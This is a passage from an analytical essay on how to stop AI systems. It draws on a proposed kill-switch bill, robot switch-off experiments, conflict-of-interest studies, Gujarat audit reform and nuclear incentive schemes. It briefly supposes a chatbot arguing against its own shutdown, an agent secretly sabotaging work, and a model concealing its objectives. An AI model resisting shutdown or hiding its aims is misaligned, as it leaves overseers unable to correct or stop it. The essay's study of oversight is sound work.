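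The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after an incident of a kind defined in the bill. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Congress had not passed the bill by early October 2026.

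Many existing duties let the regulated company decide whether the condition for stopping has been met. Under the European rule for businesses that use high-risk systems, the business judges the risk by monitoring the system against its provider's instructions. Financial interests that delay a voluntary stop can then also delay the finding that a stop is compulsory. South Korea's rule relies on an outside judgment of imminent harm, but the head of any central agency may request a stop, and no particular agency is responsible for doing so.

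Stopping an AI agent may also take more than one shutdown, because its program and the model it relies on usually run on servers that different firms control. Shutting down the program leaves the model available to others, and stopping the model doesn't recall instructions that the program has already sent. *The Law of Stop* proposes requiring each firm involved to maintain the means of stopping its part, and letting an agency order computing providers to act in an emergency. Each order would expire after a short period unless renewed, and would state the conditions for resuming. Clear conditions would lower b, since an operator that knows how to regain permission can expect a shorter interruption.

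The article discusses proposals for processors with built-in controls that would let them work only while their manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed an authorisation. A system would then stop unless someone decided that it should continue, so an operator could no longer keep it running by putting off the decision. However, a manufacturer that earned money from each renewal would have a financial reason to grant it, and a regulator would still need evidence about the system, most of which its developer holds.

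## Experiments on switching machines off and on judging with money at stake

In the worked model, operators are assumed to estimate the danger correctly and then do whatever pays best. Both assumptions can be tested, but probably no published experiment has varied what people gain or lose by stopping an advanced AI system. The closest evidence comes from people who switched off small robots with no money at stake, and from people who judged lawsuits, company accounts or factory pollution while working for one side.

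### People asked to switch off a robot

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. They knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the instruction came over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on. Its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial, then stopped at "off". Nobody pressed the participants further, and they could have left the robot running.

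All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been polite and given good advice during the game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been pushy and given bad advice. The averages for the other two combinations were 15 and 18 seconds. These averages are unreliable because each group had only eight to eleven people, and Bartneck and colleagues had to drop 11 of their 49 participants, mostly after a software fault. The robot begged in every group, so the experiment cannot show whether begging made any difference.

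Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, varied whether a robot begged to stay on. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions about their tastes. With some participants the robot joked and talked about itself, and with the others it kept to the task. The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, chosen at random, the robot immediately pleaded with them not to and said it was scared of the dark.

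After the plea, 13 of 43 people left the robot on. Without it, only 1 of 42 did. The difference is 28 percentage points, and with samples of this size the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about 13 and 42. People who switched the robot off in spite of the plea hesitated for 10 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds when it stayed silent. The robot's conversational style had no clear effect on whether people switched it off. Eight of the 14 people who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. (Some gave more than one reason.)

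One likely explanation for the different refusal rates is that Bartneck's participants were told to switch the robot off, while Horstmann's could choose whether to. Horstmann and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which every participant obeyed an order to give a robot the strongest available electric shock, or to smash a small robot with a hammer. If this explanation is right, an AI company would do better to require its staff to stop a system under stated conditions than merely to permit it. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments also used different robots and conversations.

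Neither experiment tested incentives. Bartneck's participants each received five euros whatever they did, and Horstmann's received money or course credit. Leaving the robot on endangered nobody, so participants who gave in to its plea were not shutting down a dangerous machine too late. Both robots also spoke scripted lines, and participants knew them only very briefly, whereas some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o had months to grow attached to it. A capable chatbot could also argue against being shut down, and might mention what its operator would lose.

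### Whether a stake changes what people believe

A financial interest could make people run a system they know is too dangerous, or it could make them sincerely underestimate the danger. In the first case, a regulator could still learn something by asking them for an honest estimate, but in the second, even an honest estimate would be too low.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer looked for the second effect in 1995 with a mock lawsuit. In each pair, one person represented a motorcyclist claiming $100,000 after an accident, and the other represented the car driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. They predicted what the judge had awarded, then tried to agree on a settlement. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the testimony, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with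 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely the same results. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, explain the bias by selective evaluation of information, in which people who already know which side to favour give more weight to the facts that help it. This is discouraging for AI companies, because staff who hold shares know which answer would suit them before they see any test results.

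Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff found in *Creating Convergence* that asking litigants to think about the weaknesses of their own case reduced this bias and made them more willing to settle. Before deciding whether to stop a system, an AI company could similarly require anyone who wants to keep it running to write down the best evidence for stopping it. This would cost almost nothing, but nobody knows whether it would work with billions of dollars at stake.

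Professionals can be biased too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five descriptions of ambiguous accounts. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and the rest that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. Their own valuations were also slightly more favourable to the company, but chance could explain that difference.

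The effect of eight percentage points is modest, but the set-up was also mild. The cases were hypothetical, no money depended on the answers, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors had also recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a criminal conviction, and several worried that its closure reflected badly on them. None of the cases had a clearly correct answer, so the result cannot show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's too strict.

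A second experiment tested whether people can put a bias aside when it pays to do so. Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four to negotiate the sale of a company: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Some agents received a fixed fee of $9. Others earned more if their client got a better price, or could hope for further business from the client. The agents first gave a public opinion of the company's value, which both clients saw. They then gave a private opinion, which only the experimenter saw, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million.

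A biased private valuation could not help the client and could cost the agent the $3, so an agent who had knowingly exaggerated in public had a reason to correct the figure in private. But the private valuations were biased in the same direction as the public ones, here and in a third experiment that varied how close the agent was to the client. Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their own biased opinions. However, $3 is a weak incentive, and some agents may just have repeated a number they had recently written down. Every agent had a client, including those on a fixed fee, so the overall result shows the effect of taking sides more clearly than the effect of money.

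Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process moral seduction and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. In the worked model, such a bias would distort p, the operator's estimate of the probability of disaster. If an operator's interest in keeping the system running led it to estimate half the probability that the evidence supports, an operator that meant to stop at 10 per cent would stop only when the true figure reached 20 per cent. Full liability would lower the intended threshold to 0.5 per cent, but the same bias would double the effective threshold to 1 per cent. Better incentives would still help a great deal, but only a less biased estimate could remove the remaining error.

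### Who pays the inspector

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors become more accurate when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the audit firm, so a firm with a reputation for leniency could expect more business.

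For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for 233 randomly chosen plants and left it unchanged for another 240. The two-year trial involved four changes.

| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
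| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The old fee was too low for honest work, since a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements. The four changes were meant to support one another. If only the fee had risen, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures, and with checks alone they would still have had to please the next client.

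The ordinary audits were very inaccurate. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the plants were over the legal limit, while repeat measurements found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, the audits wrongly showed 29 per cent of readings as legal.

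The reform cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained, since 39 per cent of the soot and dust readings under the reform fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat measurements.

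Plants responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, plants under the reform polluted 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) less on average than the comparison plants. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

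More truthful reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them, which probably explains this pattern. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's utilities to be cut off in over 70 per cent of cases. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so in less than 10 per cent of cases.

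Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, because reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began in the second year, with no similar jump at the other plants. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually learn to collude with the people who check them.

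Paying AI evaluators in cash instead of shares would be a much smaller reform than Gujarat's, because the company would still choose the evaluators and decide whether to keep them. A closer equivalent would be for an outside body to assign evaluators to models, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of their tests. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same chimney again about ten days later. A second team can also rerun a test on an AI model, but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe, so the checks would more easily catch evaluators who misreported results than those who chose uninformative tests.

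The Gujarat auditors who invented readings presumably knew they were false, whereas the agents in the negotiation experiment seem to have believed what they wrote. Checks and bonuses work well against lying, but removing the stake before the evaluator sees any evidence is probably more useful against sincere bias, as the lawsuit experiment suggests.

### A fine that made parents later

A penalty can also make behaviour worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied late pick-ups by parents at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, worth less than three dollars, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled over the next few weeks, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine about three months later. There was no such rise at the four centres without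 a fine.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Parents may also have learned from the size of the fine that the consequence of being late often was trivial, which they had not known before.

The same could happen to an engineer who has to decide whether to halt an AI system. Suppose halting it would cost her a $10,000 bonus, but her sense of duty is worth $12,000 to her, so she halts it. The company then introduces a $3,000 penalty for failing to halt a system when she should, and her sense of duty shrinks to $5,000 because the rule seems to put a price on the mistake. The penalty and her sense of duty now total $8,000, which is less than the bonus, so she lets the system run. A penalty above $5,000 would make her halt it again. The problem arises when a penalty is large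 enough to weaken her sense of duty but too small to replace it.

Payments for stopping might have a similar effect on staff who would otherwise raise an alarm out of conscience. However, the study covered only ten centres and a minor discourtesy. A large company with lawyers and accountants probably treats many fines as a cost already, so it has less sense of duty to lose. The result is more relevant to bonuses and penalties for individual employees than to deposits of several billion dollars.

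### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

Players in the simulated AI race described earlier chose how safely to develop AI. That choice is close to the question here but does not involve halting a running system. A direct test would need to give participants a financial stake and uncertain evidence, and have the harm fall on somebody else.

One possible design would recruit people who supervise software for a living and put each in charge of an AI agent that does programming jobs for a charity. Each job done properly earns the charity $10. In 5 per cent of jobs, the researchers secretly make the agent sabotage the work, which costs the charity $100 if the job finishes. Before each job finishes, the participant reads a log of the agent's actions and decides whether to halt it.

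The researchers would choose the logs so that suspicious signs appear in 60 per cent of sabotaged jobs and 10 per cent of sound ones. The probability of sabotage is then 24 per cent when the signs appear and about 2 per cent when they do not. The threshold b/H is roughly 10 per cent here, so the participant should halt the agent in the first case and let it run in the second. Participants would practise on past jobs with known outcomes instead of receiving these percentages, because real evidence rarely comes with a stated probability.

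The researchers would then assign participants to different kinds of pay at random.

| Pay on top of a flat fee | What a purely selfish participant would do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Has no reason to prefer either choice |
| $5 if the agent keeps running | Always let it run |
| The same $5, or $6 for any stop | Always stop it |
| The same $5, or $6 for a stop that a reviewer finds justified | Stop it when the signs appear |
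| The same $5, and a $10 deposit, lost by running on despite the signs | Stop it when the signs appear |

Real participants would also care about the charity, and the experiment would show how much money it takes to outweigh that concern. It would count late stops and needless stops separately. If people respond only to the sums, the last two kinds of pay should work equally well, so comparing them would show whether people react differently to losing a deposit than to earning a reward.

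Each participant would privately estimate the probability of sabotage before deciding, and earn a small reward for accuracy, so that beliefs could be measured separately from choices. Half would learn how they were paid before reading the log and half afterwards, as in the mock lawsuit. If the $5 bonus led people to let the agent run while they still put the risk at about 24 per cent, they would be knowingly risking the charity's money. If their estimates also fell, but only among those who knew about the bonus before reading the log, the bonus would have changed their beliefs. In some jobs, chosen at random, the agent could also ask to be left running, to test whether a plea has more effect on people who profit from agreeing.

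Such a trial would have to be much larger than the robot experiments. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in late stops from 30 to 20 per cent, it would need about 290 people in each group, or about 1,450 in all, with each person facing one suspicious log. The results still might not apply to companies, because somebody who resists a $5 bonus might not resist shares worth millions, and companies make their largest decisions in committees, under pressure from investors and rivals.

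AI companies could study larger stakes by adapting the Gujarat trial to their own evaluators. They could randomly vary who chose and paid the evaluators for each test, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. This could show whether the evaluators' reports became more accurate. It would reveal little about whether executives became more willing to act on those reports, because there are few leading developers and they rarely consider halting a major system.

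## Nuclear plants paid to stay online: the schemes and the safety record

Around 1980, American states began to reward electric utilities for keeping their nuclear reactors running and to penalize them financially when the reactors were idle. The states wanted cheaper electricity, but the schemes gave operators an incentive much like the one in proposals to let humans profit from a running AI system. The sums were far larger than any experimenter could offer, and the reactors could do great harm.

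### How the schemes worked

A nuclear reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. While it is offline, the utility has to burn more coal, oil or gas, or buy electricity from others. The extra expense is called the replacement cost. Utilities with regulated prices could usually pass this cost on to customers, so an outage cost them little. A state regulator could refuse to let a utility recover costs caused by bad management, but that meant arguing afterwards about who was to blame for each outage. The new schemes mostly replaced these arguments with rules set in advance.

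Most of the schemes used the capacity factor, which is a plant's output over a period as a share of what it could have produced at full power. *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators* (Martin, Baker and Olson, 1991) surveyed the schemes for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates reactor safety but not electricity prices. It counted 21 schemes, covering 60 reactors in 16 states. Eleven used a fixed formula to set penalties and rewards. In seven others, officials compared a plant's performance with a standard before deciding how much of the cost of replacement power the utility could recover. The remaining three adjusted the utility's income according to broader measures, such as total fuel costs.

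The terms varied a great deal, as these examples show.

| Plant | Measuring period | Neutral zone | What the utility gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Nuclear 1 and 2 | 12 months | Within 2.5 points of about 72% | Below the zone, all replacement costs for the first 30 days of outage and a tenth after that; above it, the fuel savings |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | 12 months | 60–76% | $1 million per point outside the zone |
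| Philadelphia Electric's plants | 12 months | 60–70% | 20 to 40% of the replacement costs or savings |
| Fermi 2, Michigan | Three years, rolling | None | Replacement costs below a minimum; above it, credit against later penalties |
| Diablo Canyon, California | None | None | A set price for each kilowatt-hour |

The Arkansas utility lost about $130 million in penalties between 1980 and 1987, then earned less than half a million dollars in each of the next two years. A 1983 revision to its formula made the first month of an outage expensive and later months cheap. That discouraged the utility from stopping a reactor, but gave it little reason to hurry to restart one that had already been offline for a month.

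### What one more day offline cost

New Jersey's programme had an unusually abrupt penalty, and Martin and colleagues give enough figures to estimate its size. Public Service Electric and Gas owned shares in five reactors. From 1987, the state set it a target of 70 per cent for their combined capacity factor over the calendar year. Between 60 and 80 per cent, the company neither gained nor lost. It had to bear 20 per cent of the replacement costs if the figure fell below 60 per cent, and 25 per cent if it fell below 50. The state measured the shortfall from 70 per cent rather than 60, so a company that finished the year at 59 per cent paid for eleven percentage points.

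The company reached only 54.8 per cent in 1987 and lost $19.6 million. That was a fifth of the cost of replacing the 15.2 missing points, so each point must have cost about $6.4 million to replace. If Hope Creek, a reactor 95 per cent owned by the company, had stayed offline for one more day, the combined figure for the year would have fallen by about a tenth of a point, assuming all five reactors were the same size. This would have added about $630,000 to the replacement costs. The table shows how much of this the company would have paid under the original formula and under a revision that took effect in 1990.

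| Combined capacity factor for the year | Cost of one more day, 1987 formula | Cost of one more day, 1990 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | Nothing | $190,000 |
| Falls from just above 60% to just below | $13 million | $190,000 |
| 58% | $127,000 | $190,000 |
| Falls from just above 50% to just below | $6.6 million | $250,000 |

Under the 1987 formula, the day that took the company below 60 per cent cost it as much as about a hundred further days below that line. The 1990 formula removed this jump in the penalty by counting from the edge of a narrower neutral zone, between 65 and 75 per cent. The company paid 30 per cent of the replacement costs for the first ten points below the zone, and a larger share for any points below that. At 54.8 per cent, it would have owed $19.9 million under the 1990 formula, almost exactly what it had paid in 1987. Two formulas can therefore produce nearly the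 same penalty for a bad year but give an operator very different incentives to put off a shutdown.

Suppose a one-day inspection might prevent an accident that would cost the company $1 billion. At 58 per cent under the old formula, the inspection was worth its cost if it reduced the chance of the accident by more than about 0.013 percentage points. At the 60 per cent line, it had to reduce that chance by 1.3 percentage points. The count restarted each January, so a company just above the line could lose $13 million by stopping a reactor on 30 December but nothing by stopping it on 2 January.

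There is no sign that the company ever delayed a repair for this reason. At state hearings in 1989, New Jersey's utilities testified that the programme had not appreciably affected how they managed their reactors or measurably harmed safety. The utilities were unlikely to admit to a regulator that money had influenced their safety decisions, but they also disliked the penalties, and evidence of harm would have helped them end the programme.

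Southern California Edison, the main owner of San Onofre in California, neither gained nor lost money when a reactor's capacity factor over a fuel cycle of about 18 months was between 55 and 80 per cent (75 per cent for the oldest reactor). Of the eight cycles with results, four ended between 55 and 57 per cent and two between 80 and 82. This is weak evidence that managers aimed for the edges of this range. Eight results are too few to rule out chance, the payments appear to have risen gradually from the edges, and the utility said it did not run the site to suit the target.

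### What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected to

The Commission had already considered the effects of financial pressure after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The NRC's *Financial Disincentives to Safety* describes the inquiry into whether a utility's finances affected safety, whether inspectors could use them to tell when it might be tempted to cut corners, and whether financial regulators' requirements made plants less safe. In 1981, the staff acknowledged some financial disincentives to safety but thought their effect was small, because every plant had to obey the technical conditions of its licence and anything a utility might gain by taking risks was small compared with the value of the plant and the cost of cleaning up after an accident.

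The second argument holds only if the risk is large enough. Suppose an accident would cost a utility $5 billion, roughly what Fermi 2 cost to build. To save $13 million by staying above New Jersey's 60 per cent line, a purely self-interested utility would accept any added chance of such an accident below about 1 in 385. It would therefore accept an added chance of 1 in 1,000, even though people living nearby would consider that far too high.

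By 1990, the Commission was worried enough about the state programmes to draft a policy on them. *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities* (Chilk, 1990) records that all the commissioners approved publishing the draft, although the chairman thought it unnecessary for the time being. Under the draft, a desirable scheme encourages utilities to make lasting improvements in operation and maintenance, which prevent unexpected shutdowns. These shutdowns strain the operators and safety systems and could occasionally lead to a more serious event. A scheme is undesirable if it encourages utilities to run a plant that may have safety problems, or to restart it before it is ready, just to meet a target.

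Two of the Commission's main concerns were sharp thresholds, like New Jersey's, and short measuring periods, like the six months Florida used. With a short period, a maintenance shutdown can ruin this year's figure even if it improves the next three. Suppose a plant would reach 66 per cent in an ordinary year and pays a penalty below 60. A 30-day stop lowers its annual figure to about 58 per cent, but its three-year average only to about 63. Averaging therefore greatly reduces the benefit of moving a repair from December to January, though it doesn't necessarily make the stop cheaper overall, since with a rolling average the same 30 days count in three successive assessments.

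The Commission also objected to schemes with no neutral zone, where every small change in output brings a reward or a penalty. But a neutral zone isn't enough by itself. New Jersey's first formula had a wide one, but it measured penalties from the middle of the zone, so as soon as output fell below the zone, the company paid a penalty covering half the zone's width.

An AI company could easily create the same problem in a customer contract. Suppose it promises to refund a month's fees if its service is available for less than 99.9 per cent of that month, which allows about 43 minutes offline. An engineer who wants to stop the system after 42 minutes of interruptions would face both a sharp threshold and a short measuring period, because about one more minute offline would trigger the full refund. A refund that grew gradually with each hour offline would be safer.

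### Paying for good safety scores

One possible remedy is to pay utilities for safety as well as output, which Massachusetts tried at Pilgrim. Boston Edison agreed to the new scheme in 1989, after the plant had been out of service for 33 months. Besides $1 million for each point of capacity factor, the scheme included payments for five indicators, such as automatic emergency shutdowns and maintenance backlog, and for the plant's average score in the Commission's periodic safety assessments, where lower scores were better. The company earned $500,000 for each tenth of a point below 1.6 and lost the same amount for each tenth above 1.8.

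The Commission opposed the use of these scores. They were meant to show its inspectors which problems needed attention, and a utility with money at stake might concentrate on improving its score instead of fixing the problems. Martin and colleagues explain that the Commission also worried about its inspectors' relationship with plant staff, who told them about problems that routine inspections might miss. If a worse score could cost the company half a million dollars, staff and managers would have a reason to keep quiet. A large penalty could also leave a poorly rated plant with less money for the repairs it needed most.

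The payments also favored output over safety scores. Outside the neutral zone, each day of full output at Pilgrim was worth about $274,000, so two extra days online more than made up for a safety score a tenth of a point worse. New York had proposed a scheme in 1986 that would have based rewards and penalties largely on the Commission's safety scores and given cash bonuses to staff at plants that did well, but the state withdrew the proposal.

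The environmental audits in Gujarat avoided this problem by paying auditors for accurate readings, whether or not they favored the factory. Pilgrim's scheme paid the operator for good results. An AI company that based executives' bonuses on its models' safety test results would repeat Pilgrim's mistake, because the executives would profit from easier tests and unreported problems.

### The Commission's final advice

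The nuclear industry largely agreed with the Commission. Colvin (1990), writing for an industry body that included every nuclear utility, warned that badly designed incentives could lead plant staff to make less cautious decisions. He asked for gradual penalties and a neutral zone centred on the target.

Egan (1990), a former reactor engineer who had become a lawyer, wanted to go further and stop the states from rewarding capacity factor at all. A reactor may legally run at the temperature and power limits that protect its fuel, but careful engineers normally stay well inside them. Egan feared that the schemes would encourage engineers to run at those limits all the time, and to return to full power as quickly as the rules allowed after every shutdown. He compared this to a road where one police force fines motorists for driving below the speed limit, whatever the weather, while another fines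 them for exceeding it even slightly. (His law firm represented nuclear utilities, which had their own reasons to dislike the penalties.)

Egan argued that safety depends partly on engineers' judgement in cases that no rule foresaw, and that a financial incentive would affect that judgement. State regulators had argued that such schemes were harmless because engineers had to respect the safety limits anyway, but this is reasonable only if the limits already account for every danger. Rules for AI are much less complete than those for reactors, so more would depend on the judgement of the people in charge.

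The Commission received 37 comments and changed little in its draft. The final version, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), which the staff submitted for approval that May, advised states to use a fairly broad neutral zone and suggested rolling averages over three or four years. It also listed features states might consider, such as targets based on the industry's average performance and equal opportunities for rewards and penalties.

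Another of these features was the "banking" of good performance to offset later bad performance, as at Fermi 2. A utility with three points banked could take a reactor offline for about eleven days without paying a penalty, though it could not use that credit again.

Diablo Canyon had an even longer horizon, because its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, had accepted a 28-year agreement that tied the plant's income to the electricity it produced. Over such a period, neglecting a reactor probably loses far more output than it gains. Martin and colleagues report that spending on operation and maintenance rose by 20 to 25 per cent after the agreement took effect in 1988, and that the company preferred taking a reactor offline for maintenance to running it in poor condition. This is mostly the company's own account, and the company was pleased with the agreement. The agreement also created an independent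 committee to monitor safety, so money wasn't the only influence.

According to both versions of the policy, incentive schemes probably had little influence on reactor safety. This was an informed opinion, as the Commission had not analysed the schemes' effects in detail. It is plausible partly because the schemes were weak, and a scheme that barely changes how much a plant runs is unlikely to change its safety much. The penalties could be large compared with a plant's operating budget, but were small compared with the utility's total revenue. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) summarises research from the time, which found that the programmes had only mixed success in raising capacity factors.

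### Reactors that live on market prices

Deregulation gave plant owners a much stronger incentive to keep reactors running. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that earned market prices for their electricity and could no longer pass the cost of an outage on to customers. Davis and Wolfram calculate that a 2,000-megawatt plant earned about $120,000 for each extra hour online. Nearly all of this was profit, because fuel was cheap and staff were paid whether or not the plant ran. A reactor half that size would lose about $1.3 million in profit for each day offline. That is ten times what Public Service Electric and Gas lost per day at 58 per cent under New Jersey's first formula, or about five times after adjusting for inflation.

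Davis and Wolfram found that output from the sold reactors rose by about 10 per cent compared with the others, mainly because outages became rarer and shorter. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed the increase with more years of data. The largest gains came in spring and autumn, when most reactors refuel. Shorter refuelling stops could mean better planning or the hurried work that the Commission had feared.

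Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, examined several measures of safety to find out which it was. She used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not. Suppose, to use invented figures, that emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.7 at the rest. The drop of 0.2 at the unsold reactors suggests that 0.2 of the 0.4 drop at the sold ones would have happened anyway, so she would attribute the remaining 0.2 to the sale.

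The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the sales. This is more plausible because the sales depended largely on which states deregulated, rather than on buyers picking the reactors that were about to improve. According to Davis and Wolfram, utilities sold their nuclear plants in every state where regulators pressed for sales of power plants, except California.

Hausman found that safety improved after the sales even though output rose. Davis and Wolfram had also found fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, although chance could explain the decrease (p = 0.09). Their estimate ruled out an increase of more than about 5 per cent.

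Lei and Tsai (*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, 2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures of reactor safety. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, they found that the sales had a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was no longer significant in the pre-2008 data or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (*Comment*, 2019) replied to their criticisms in the same volume of the journal.

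Two years could easily matter this much. If the 48 sold reactors averaged one emergency shutdown every two years, they would have 24 in a typical year, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by five. A couple of unusually good years could then look like a lasting improvement. The two sides disagree about whether the sales made reactors safer, but neither reports that they made them more dangerous. A study of deregulation in American aviation, American railways and British nuclear power, reported in edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, also found no widespread lapses in safety.

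### Why a good record may say little about catastrophes

Ten years without a serious accident would not rule out even a large increase in the risk of one. Suppose each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in any year. Over ten years, 48 reactors would have about a 95 per cent chance of having none. If the sales had tripled the risk, that chance would still be 87 per cent.

Researchers count minor events instead because there are enough of them to compare, but Davis and Wolfram call emergency shutdowns a "highly imperfect measure of safety". One problem is that if managers keep running a reactor that should be shut down because of a hidden defect, it has no emergency shutdown that year and looks better than a plant that stopped. A low count can come from good maintenance or good luck, and only an inspection can show which.

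Some counts also depend on how honestly operators report. Bizet (2017) studied safety events at French nuclear plants and found that local monitoring made plants comply better with reporting rules but did not affect how carefully they were run. A closely watched plant could therefore appear to have more problems because it reported more of them. This applies less to emergency shutdowns, which are hard to conceal, than to smaller faults that staff have to report themselves. AI companies also report many of their own incidents, so a drop in reported incidents could mean either that their systems became safer or that the companies became less candid.

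The Commission closely supervised the reactors throughout, whoever owned them, by inspecting them and enforcing the terms of their licences. Wolak and Taylor count the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations among the reasons for the industry's relative success in managing risk. They also warn that changes in the electricity industry have created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances, and that safety regulation may have to change as a result. So the record shows at most that plants with a strong financial interest in running can be safe under heavy supervision, and it doesn't show whether they would be safe without it.

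### When profit and safety agree

Hausman explained in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) that plant managers in a competitive market have their own interest in avoiding safety incidents. Suppose a pump is wearing out. Replacing it now takes the reactor offline for two days. If the managers wait, there is a one in five chance that the pump fails and forces a 20-day outage, so waiting means an average of four days offline. A company that earns money only while the reactor runs will replace the pump whatever the price of electricity, because a higher price raises the cost of both outages in the same proportion. A utility that can pass all its costs on to customers has much less reason to replace the pump early.

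Suppose the same reactor has a crack that doesn't affect its output. Repairing it also takes two days. Leaving it until the next refuelling carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost society $100 billion, of which the company would bear $5 billion. Society's expected loss is $10 million, which easily justifies the repair, but the company's is only $500,000. The company will shut down to repair the crack only if a day offline costs it less than $250,000.

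| Company's loss per day offline | Does it stop to replace the pump? | Does it stop to repair the crack? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It has no financial reason to | Yes |
| $127,000 (New Jersey's first formula, at 58%) | Yes | Yes |
| $1.3 million (market prices) | Yes | No |

In this example, a small stake in running the reactor works better than no stake or a large one. It is enough to make the company prevent breakdowns, but not enough to outweigh its share of the losses from a possible disaster. Real companies may be more cautious, and the Commission can order repairs, but the example shows how stronger incentives could reduce unplanned shutdowns and still make a rare disaster more likely. The most worrying defects don't affect output for years, such as the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

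AI companies face both kinds of problem. A fault that crashes a model or produces useless answers drives customers away, so a company that earns money from running the model will want to fix it quickly. But a model that conceals its objectives may keep serving customers well. Anthropic's daily sales are also far larger than the loss in the last row of the table.

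## Case reports of shutdowns that came late

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, found corrosion that had been spreading for at least four years. In the months before, the plant's owner and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had argued about when the reactor should be shut down. Investigators later reconstructed that argument almost day by day. Investigations like this one can sometimes show what the people in charge knew, whom they consulted and what they feared losing, which can't be learned from counts of shutdowns.

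### Cracks at similar reactors

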